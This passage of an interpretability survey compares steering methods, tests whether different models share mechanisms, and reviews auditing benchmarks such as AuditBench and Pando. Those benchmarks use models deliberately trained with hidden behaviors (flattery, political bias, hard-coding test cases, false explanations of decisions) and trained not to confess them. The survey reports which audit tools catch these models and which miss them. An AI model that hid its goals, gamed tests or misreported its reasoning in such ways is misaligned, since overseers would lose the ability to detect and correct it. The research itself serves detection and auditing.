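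They compared SNR with three other predictors, and the ranking of the four hardly depends on the model. On Pearson correlation, SNR comes first in five of the six models and is 0.01 behind in the sixth. On Spearman's rho, alignment (the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences) comes first in all six. The other two predictors, which are more complex geometric measures, are third and fourth in every model on both statistics.

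A researcher can use these predictors to anticipate that a steering vector will fail, but not to learn why. Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same datasets, that one direction is too simple to capture behaviors that a model represents nonlinearly. But low SNR can also mean that a direction exists and was estimated poorly. When Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which the concept was a single direction mixed with other features, SNR had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched the true one. Better data would help if the estimate is poor, but not if the behavior has no single direction.

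### Comparing steering methods on several models

Large retests show whether a method works on new models but are less useful for choosing between methods. Da Silva and colleagues directly compare only function vectors and task vectors. Their summary percentages pool all the models, so they don't show how often the ranking of the two methods changes from one model to the next. Studies that compare steering methods model by model are smaller.

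In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two steering methods, difference-in-means and one that uses the weights of a linear classifier, or probe, as the steering vector, on 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted steering as successful if the response included the concept and still answered the prompt coherently.

| Model | Difference-in-means | Probe |
|---|---|---|
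| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.1% | 18.4% |

The ranking changes between models, but difference-in-means is the safer choice. Always using it would lose at most 2.3 points, while choosing the probe for its result on Gemma would lose 8 points on Qwen. The reversal may also depend on the steering strengths tested, because the rates seem to be averages over 45 strengths for difference-in-means and 18 for the probe. The probe needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on Llama than on the other two models, so a setting copied from Gemma would ruin Llama's output.

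The gap between these methods was much larger on another task. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well steering makes a model answer in a chosen language. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-in-means averaged more than 80% across 32 languages, while the probe averaged 48.6%.

Combining methods can reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) compares trained tokens, each standing for a behavior, with written instructions. The tokens did better on Qwen3 models, but the two were nearly equal on Llama3-8B, at 39.5% and 40.2%. Using both worked best in every model family tested.

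The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covers 23 methods but only two sizes of one model, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. It scores responses for concept, relevance and fluency, as in *AXBENCH*. The rank correlation between the two sizes, calculated from the paper's results on English prompts, is 0.87 across all methods and a random control, but only 0.53 among the ten best methods on the smaller model.

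A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token, ranked first on both model sizes. Its lead depended on having 144 training examples per concept. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, a written prompt ranked first on both sizes.

Some of the largest changes in rank may come from the methods' settings. SSV, which trains a single added vector, fell from 11th on the smaller model to 19th on the larger one, and its gain in score dropped from 0.36 to 0.06. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for SSV on both models. They also applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one.

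They then measured side effects on 11 tests of fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other qualities. On both models, no activation-based method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without doing more damage on average. That average weighted the 11 tests equally, so they also tried a million random sets of weights. The result held for at least 99.8% of the sets on each model. When they concentrated the weight on a few tests, it held for 89% of the sets on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one.

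## Whether different models share the same internal mechanisms

Interpretability researchers often study small models in the hope that larger ones work the same way. This hope rests on the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits. The evidence supports only a weak form of this hypothesis. Even when two models share a mechanism, so that each method has the same thing to find in both, the ranking of methods can change, and it can also stay the same when the mechanisms differ.

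### The original claim and early tests

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence came from image classifiers, many of which have curve detectors in their early layers. They wrote that researchers could build a kind of periodic table of features and recognize its entries in every model if the strongest form of the claim were true, but would have to choose a few important models and study each one separately if it were mostly false. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compares networks to animals with similar anatomies and says that even the connections between features recur when the architecture and training data differ.

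Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) extended the claim to language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where they found induction heads in models of many sizes.

Other early results were less clear. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that Gurnee and colleagues found only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. The review notes that neurons with several meanings may have hidden some shared features, and that later comparisons using SAEs found much more similarity.

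In 2024, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that the same algorithms appeared across model sizes and stages of training, although the components that carried them out varied. Lieberum and colleagues had tried circuit analysis on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla in 2023. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes their evidence as mixed, since the standard techniques worked but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing.

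### The same algorithm with different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the hypothesis on small networks that they could reverse-engineer completely. One example is addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from 0 after 112. A network can do this by treating numbers as rotations. It chooses a frequency k, turns each input a into an angle 2πka/113, and adds the two angles. It then scores every possible answer c in proportion to

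cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the right answer. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and a network can combine any few of them.

Chughtai and colleagues showed that this algorithm is a special case of one that works for every finite group, a mathematical structure whose elements combine by a fixed rule. The general version replaces rotations with other matrices, and each set of matrices takes the place of a frequency. Their main example was a network that combines the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. The network used two of the six available sets of matrices. These two sets explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing everything else reduced the error on test examples by 70%.

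Networks with different architectures, trained on different groups, all learned this algorithm, but which sets they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, from weak universality, in which models follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Their results support the weak form and contradict the strong one, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

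If one network uses frequencies 3 and 17, another may not, but the procedure that identified those frequencies could work on both networks.

Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same modular addition task learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes this and argues that the neurons' inputs have equivalent geometry in these networks. Whether two circuits count as the same can therefore depend on the level of description.

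### Timing, position and function

Trott proposes five ways that components of two models can correspond, and tests two of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token.

| Kind of correspondence | What the models have in common | Result for these heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job | Not tested |
| Developmental | They appear at the same point in training | Consistent |
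| Positional | They sit in the same or a similar layer | Limited |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | Not tested |
| Configurational | They occupy similar regions of weight or activation space | Not tested |

The test used nine random seeds for each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. For every attention head, Trott measured the average share of attention that each token in a set of English stories gave to the token before it. Heads that attended strongly to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four models. They emerged slightly earlier and more sharply in the larger models. The layer where they formed was less predictable. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

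The correlations overstate how closely the models agree in timing. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one model and 0.95 between models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. All the models were trained on the same data, so the timing may differ in another model family. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the results do not show that the heads do the same job in each model.

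Attention heads in two models can show similar patterns but function differently. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M both have heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it, which is the clue to its meaning. The researchers then put extra words between the clue and the ambiguous word, or changed the clue's part of speech. The heads in the small model mostly stopped attending to the clue, but several heads in the larger model still attended to it. Testing only the original sentences could have led researchers to conclude that the two models share a mechanism.

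Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the attention heads in retrained models instead of only one type of head. They trained 26 designs of GPT-like models, most of them 50 times from different seeds. For each head, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run and averaged these similarities. In an eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models.

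Part of this dip may come from how similarity is measured. Heads within an early layer resemble one another, so almost any of them will have a close match in another run, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive and harder to match. Even so, a researcher who identifies a particular middle-layer head can't assume that a retrained model has one like it.

Bali and colleagues also found that switching the optimizer from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads in the deeper models much more consistent while leaving the models' predictions about equally good. Two models with the same design, data and performance can therefore differ in how typical their heads are. The running vectors that the heads write to were more stable than the heads, but the researchers used a different similarity measure for them, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

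### Measures of circuit overlap

Other comparisons measure how similar two circuits are. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic are 52% to 82% structurally similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated circuits would be.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows that circuits for different tasks can overlap heavily. In Gemma-2 models, circuits found with EAP-IG for different tasks shared between 62% and 100% of their components (components in both circuits divided by components in either). The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical in some cases. Removing another task's circuit usually damaged performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. High overlap may therefore mean only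 that both circuits include the same general-purpose components.

Model family also does not reliably predict how similar two models' mechanisms are. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) grouped tasks by how well a circuit for one task worked on the others. The groupings were moderately similar across five models, but the degree of similarity was not simply related to model family or size.

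### Shared key-value heads and concentrated circuits

Venkatesh argues that a model's attention design matters more than its size. An attention head compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to set the attention weights, then moves the information in the value vectors. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5, like many recent models, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory.

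Venkatesh removed heads one after another and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Induction on random tokens | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Facts this model knows | 36 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Facts all tested models in the family know | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |

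The Qwen models broke after fewer removals in every comparison. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits. If so, many large models could be easier to analyze than their size suggests.

However, one removal is a bigger intervention in Qwen than in Pythia. Removing a shared key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables all six query heads that depend on it. The six removals in the induction test therefore disabled between 6 and 36 of the model's 336 query heads, depending on how many fell in the same group. In Pythia-1.4B, the removals disabled 22 of 384 query heads. The Qwen circuit could therefore be more or less concentrated than the Pythia circuit when both are measured in query heads.

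The IOI and fact results may also reflect general damage to the model. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important group is in layer 0, the first layer, so removing it may damage everything the model does later. Venkatesh's lists of the most important heads support this suspicion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top heads for IOI and for facts belong to the same group of six, and in Qwen2.5-7B they again share a group. Tracking two names in a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so a group that both tasks depend on may do something that nearly all text requires.

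As a control, Venkatesh removed randomly chosen heads from middle layers, which did not hurt performance on IOI. This shows that the layer-0 group is unusually important, but not that it is specific to the task. Venkatesh did not report how well the model predicts ordinary text without the group, which would be a better control. This objection applies less to the induction result, because the heads with high induction scores in the Qwen models are mostly in middle and late layers.

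Even a fair count could not isolate the effect of attention design, because Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The fact test also used different prompts for the two models, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen questions to answer.

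A concentrated circuit can also be hard for some methods to find. On IOI with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Venkatesh needed to remove only one part to break the behavior, but in MIB, exact edge patching did far worse on that model than on GPT-2. Removing one necessary part is enough to break a behavior, but a method must find all the other parts as well to recover a faithful circuit.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

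If models share mechanisms, a circuit from a small model should help to locate the corresponding circuit in a large one. Shao and colleagues tested this directly. They start with a list s of importance scores for the heads and MLP layers of the small model, and multiply it by a matrix W to get a score for each component of the large model:

ŝ = sW

A sigmoid function turns each score into a weight m between 0 and 1. The large model then runs with every component's activation set to

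m · (original activation) + (1 − m) · (altered activation).

Training adjusts W to keep the output close to the normal output and the average weight low. In the strictest test, the researchers trained W on all tasks except one and used it to predict the circuit for the remaining task. The table compares the result with running an integrated-gradients method directly on the large model. The scores are CPR averages over six tasks for Llama and five for Qwen, and a random matrix scores about 0.25.

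| Small model → large model | Direct attribution | Transferred circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

Transfer beat direct attribution only for the 3B Llama model, where direct attribution barely worked. On addition, for instance, direct attribution scored 0.26 and the transferred circuit scored 0.51. Shao and colleagues suggest that small models give cleaner signals, which the matrix can transfer to a model where direct attribution is less reliable. A poor setting could also have weakened direct attribution, as using too few integration points did in Arora and colleagues' tests.

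Some of the transferred circuits' success doesn't depend on the small model's circuit. When the researchers shuffled the small model's scores before multiplying them by W, the 3B model's result on ARC Easy fell only from 0.47 to 0.40. For this task, W had apparently learned which components of the large model are useful in general. On subtraction, shuffling reduced the score from 0.49 to 0.25, so the small model's circuit did matter there. Training W requires many runs of the large model, which makes the method similar to learning a mask on that model. It therefore saves compute only if researchers reuse the same W for many tasks.

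The result for GPT-2 is the most discouraging. IOI in GPT-2 small is the best-studied circuit, yet its transfer to GPT-2 medium scored 0.25, compared with 1.42 for direct attribution. This shows that knowing the smaller model's circuit is not yet a substitute for analyzing the larger model. The two models may still solve IOI in the same way, since the low score could also be due to noisy importance scores or to using a single matrix, which may be too simple to describe how the components correspond.

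### SAE features from different seeds

SAEs add a second source of variation, because two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched features one to one between two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others.

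Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other SAE was only loosely related. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not list every feature the model uses.

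Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the unmatched features matter less than you would expect from their number. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to span the same region of activation space in every run. This suggests the SAEs often captured the same information but divided it along different directions.

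The study also compared SAE designs at similar levels of sparsity.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Basic ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

The ranking by reproducibility is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by reconstruction, so a researcher who wants features another laboratory would also find can't rely on the reconstruction score alone to choose a design.

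Matching directions may not be the right test of whether two features are the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing either feature in a matched pair has the same effect on the output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this check rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

### The case for and against universality

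The best argument for universality is that most apparent counterexamples compare models' parts when they should compare their computations. Individual SAE features vary with the seed, but the regions they span recur. Attention heads vary more than the residual stream vectors they write to. The group-operation networks use different sets of matrices but the same algorithm. Models may also become more alike as they improve. Trott found that the training curves of larger Pythia models were more strongly correlated, and cites the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which predicts that larger models trained on more data will converge. If they do converge, tests on small models understate how much frontier models have in common.

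Critics can reply that universality is easier to confirm when mechanisms are described more abstractly. Any two models that answer IOI correctly must identify the name that occurs once, so we learn little about their internals by finding that they share this algorithm. Someone who wants to monitor or edit a model has to know which components to use, and models differ most at the level of components. There is also no clear trend toward convergence. In Bali and colleagues' tests, deeper models had less consistent middle layers, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs. Much of the evidence for universality also comes from closely related models, such as Pythia models that were all trained on the same data.

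The evidence favors the view that different models share broad algorithms but not specific components. There is too little evidence to say whether frontier models are converging on the same mechanisms, because nearly all of these studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Why rankings don't follow from universality

Interpretability methods can rank differently on two models that share a mechanism. For example, if the shared circuit is saturated in only one model, integrated gradients may beat attribution patching on that model and tie with it on the other.

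The ranking can change even within a single model, as it did between the CPR and CMD scores for Llama on MCQA. The choice of altered sentence can also matter, as it did for GPT-2 small on IOI. Instability that comes from the score or the altered input would remain however similar the models were.

Conversely, a ranking can be stable across models with different mechanisms. The ten InterpBench networks that Geng and colleagues used have different built-in circuits, yet EAP-IG had the highest average agreement on all ten. The direct attribution scores in Shao and colleagues' appendix are another example. The table shows the average CPR of the three methods they ran on each large model.

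| Model | NAP-IG-inputs | NAP-IG-activations | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The three methods rank in the same order on all four models, including the Qwen models, to which circuits barely transferred. NAP-IG-inputs is also first or tied for first in 20 of the 22 pairings of model and task, and never trails the best method by more than 0.17. The methods are closely related, which makes this an easy case, but a researcher could have used the Llama results to choose the best one for Qwen without knowing how the models' circuits correspond.

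SAEs with similar scores can also have different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. With one common design, the SAE trained on 5 million activations came close to the one trained on 500 million on reconstruction and on detecting concepts from a single feature, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the larger-data SAE. With 50 million activations, 29% did. *PhysSAE* (2026) similarly reports that, in networks trained to solve physics equations, a measure of causal localization was stable across network seeds even though the SAE features varied across SAE seeds.

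A ranking of localization methods carries over to a new model only if that model meets the methods' assumptions about as well as the original models did. For example, the models need to be similar in how strongly their components interact and how many of their activations are saturated. Researchers can measure these properties without first finding the new model's circuits. Comparing noising and denoising scores for its heads, for instance, gives some warning that scoring components one at a time may fail, whether or not its circuit resembles the one in GPT-2.

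## Auditing tests on models with planted behaviors

Scores such as CPR measure how well a method explains a behavior that researchers have already chosen, but an auditor often doesn't know what, if anything, a model does wrong. Several groups therefore rank tools by how often they help an auditor find a behavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model. The rankings depend heavily on how the researchers did that training.

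### How an auditing test works

Researchers call a model with a planted behavior a "model organism." They know the behavior, but the auditor has to identify it using a set of tools. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the auditor names the right behavior. To measure how much a tool helps, the researchers compare this rate with the baseline rate of an auditor who has the same access to the model but not the tool. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations.

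*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind, in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams found it, using SAEs, behavioral attacks and analysis of the training data. A team can take this test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later tests therefore use an auditing agent, a language model that runs the investigation by itself and can repeat it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that when agents investigated the same model, interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to success. That result comes from a single model organism, so it may not hold for others.

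### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on a wider range of models. It uses 56 model organisms, made by planting four versions of each of 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

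The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained half of the models on transcripts of 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior.

At this stage, many of the models described their hidden behavior when prompted. The document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained all the models not to confess. They trained half with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses that reveal nothing, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalizes confessions and reduced them further than SFT did.

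The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and add to its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). After producing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten behaviors the model might have, and another language model judges whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent on each model 16 times with no added tools and 16 times with each of 12 tools.

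Five of the tools are white-box: SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and two kinds of steering vector, one meant to make the model more honest and the other to make it confess. Four are basic black-box tools. Prefilling lets the agent choose the first words of the model's reply. User sampling has the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and text completion has it continue plain text outside the chat format. The fourth tool gives the agent summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, has had with the model. The remaining three are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

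The scaffolded tools did best overall. The agent found the behavior in 58.0% of attempts with scaffolded text completion, 53.2% with scaffolded user sampling and 51.6% with scaffolded prefilling. With chat alone, it found the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. The basic versions of the same tools made almost no difference. Two tools lowered the success rate, Petri to 30.9% and honesty steering to 22.3%.

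### Which tools change place

These overall rates combine very different results for the four kinds of training.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training not to confess | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, up from 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Roughly the same, at about 34% | Modest gain |
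| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

White-box tools clearly raised the success rate for only one kind of training, and even there not all of them helped. Honesty steering was 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Most of the gain came from activation oracles and from steering the model toward confession, since the logit lens and SAEs added little.

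Scaffolded text completion ranks first overall almost entirely because of its results on the document-trained models. Those models were trained on plain text, and the tool has them continue plain text. Its success rate on the transcript-trained models, calculated from the published averages, is only about 31%. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better. An auditor who picked scaffolded text completion for its overall rank would probably have lost little on the KTO models, but only because no tool improved much on chat alone.

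The smaller differences may be noise. Each tool had 224 attempts per kind of training, so chance could shift a success rate near 35% by up to 6 points in either direction. All the tools are also compared with the same chat-only baseline, so if those attempts succeeded unusually often by chance, most of the tools would look harmful.

The ranking also varies by behavior. With Petri's summaries, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to detect models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, chat alone did better, with 60 successes compared with 37 for Petri. For one document-trained model with SFT, the agent identified skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion. No white-box tool helped with the model that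 favors Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling revealed this bias in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained version with SFT and 14 on the transcript-trained one, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

A tool can produce good evidence without raising the success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the attempts where the basic text completion tool was available, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version may rank higher mainly because the helper model writes many prompts.

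Misleading output is another cause. Models under honesty steering often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

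AuditBench therefore ranks combinations of a tool and an agent. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger agent might make better use of the white-box tools or need less scaffolding. The results also depend on how much work went into each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the models, all trained with SFT, and this could have favored those settings.

A low success rate can also mean that the planted behavior is weak. All the Llama models showed their planted behavior more often than the original Llama did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a later check of the benchmark's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B, in which only 7 of 13 met two conditions fixed in advance. The model had to show the behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval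 for its lead over the original Qwen model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points.

In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly taught the models to write a user's message where the assistant's should be. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. Scaffolded text completion and scaffolded user sampling were the top two tools before and after the correction.

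### Models that explain their decisions

An auditor can also ask a model why it made a decision. If the model answers truthfully, a white-box tool may add nothing, and a tool that seems to help may only reveal what good prompting would have. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando* and designed a benchmark to control for it.

One study fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of the ten. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and another third learned to give a false explanation based on information the rule doesn't use. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

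The auditor sees ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool on the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of these 90 cases on which the rule gives the same answer as the audited model.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any auditor could reach with the given information, then

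Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The mutual information I measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X learns about Y from W. If the explanation already contains the whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can improve the score.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. For the "prompted explanation", the auditor starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model finish it. RelP is the modified gradient method from the circuit comparisons.

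| Added information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Prompted explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity to input tokens | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

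The prompted explanation ranks first when explanations are true and last when they are false. The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated from these averages, is only 0.05, partly because most of the other methods are nearly tied and their order changes easily. An auditor who chose the prompted explanation because it did best on truthful models would score 3.3 points below the best method on models without explanations and 5.6 points below it on models with false ones. RelP scores 2.4 points below the best method on truthful models and has the top score on the others, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who can't tell whether a model is being truthful. RelP was much less reliable for finding circuits.

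RelP's advantage was larger with less data. When the auditor saw only three decisions, RelP added about 10 points on the models with no explanation or a false one. It was also better at identifying which information a rule uses than at predicting decisions. It scored 78.4% on F1, a combined measure of missed and wrongly named items, on models without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the auditor with no tool. Ten decisions are often too few to determine exact thresholds, such as a risk score above 70, even when the auditor knows that risk matters.

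To explain why the other white-box tools failed, Zhong and colleagues scored each piece of information with each tool and measured what the scores depended on. Whether the rule used the information accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% of the variation in plain gradient scores, but 2% or less for the logit lens and SAE features. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which piece of information was being scored. The logit lens and SAE features showed what the model was reading, but not what affected its decision.

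A better analysis of the ten decisions can help about as much as the gradient methods. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches for decision rules consistent with the examples and predicts by a vote among them. Without access to the model's activations, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to the scores for plain gradients. However, they knew what form the rule takes when they wrote the program, and a real auditor would not.

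### Different training, same behavior

AuditBench shows that training affects how hard a model is to audit, but its four versions of a behavior could also differ in how strongly the models show it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk with up to seven methods, which they tuned so that nearly all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points.

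The researchers then tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. How well these tools revealed a quirk still depended strongly on the training method. The order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest to interpret, was mostly inconsistent across quirks, tools and base models. However, models that learned the quirk as part of their normal post-training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, were often among the hardest to interpret.

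Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other random orders, the scores hardly changed. But different training data for the submarine quirk changed the scores substantially, even though the models mentioned submarines equally often. The study doesn't rank the four tools because their scores are in different units. It does show that a training method can make a quirk easy to find with one tool and hard to find with another, which can change a ranking.

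The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with the version from before the quirk training. Activation oracles did about equally well on all versions of the Italian food quirk without this comparison, but their success varied widely with it. An auditor of a real model may not have an earlier version known to be free of the behavior.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that they had lost some general conversational ability and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original Gemma model's. Some gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which put prompted explanation at a disadvantage.

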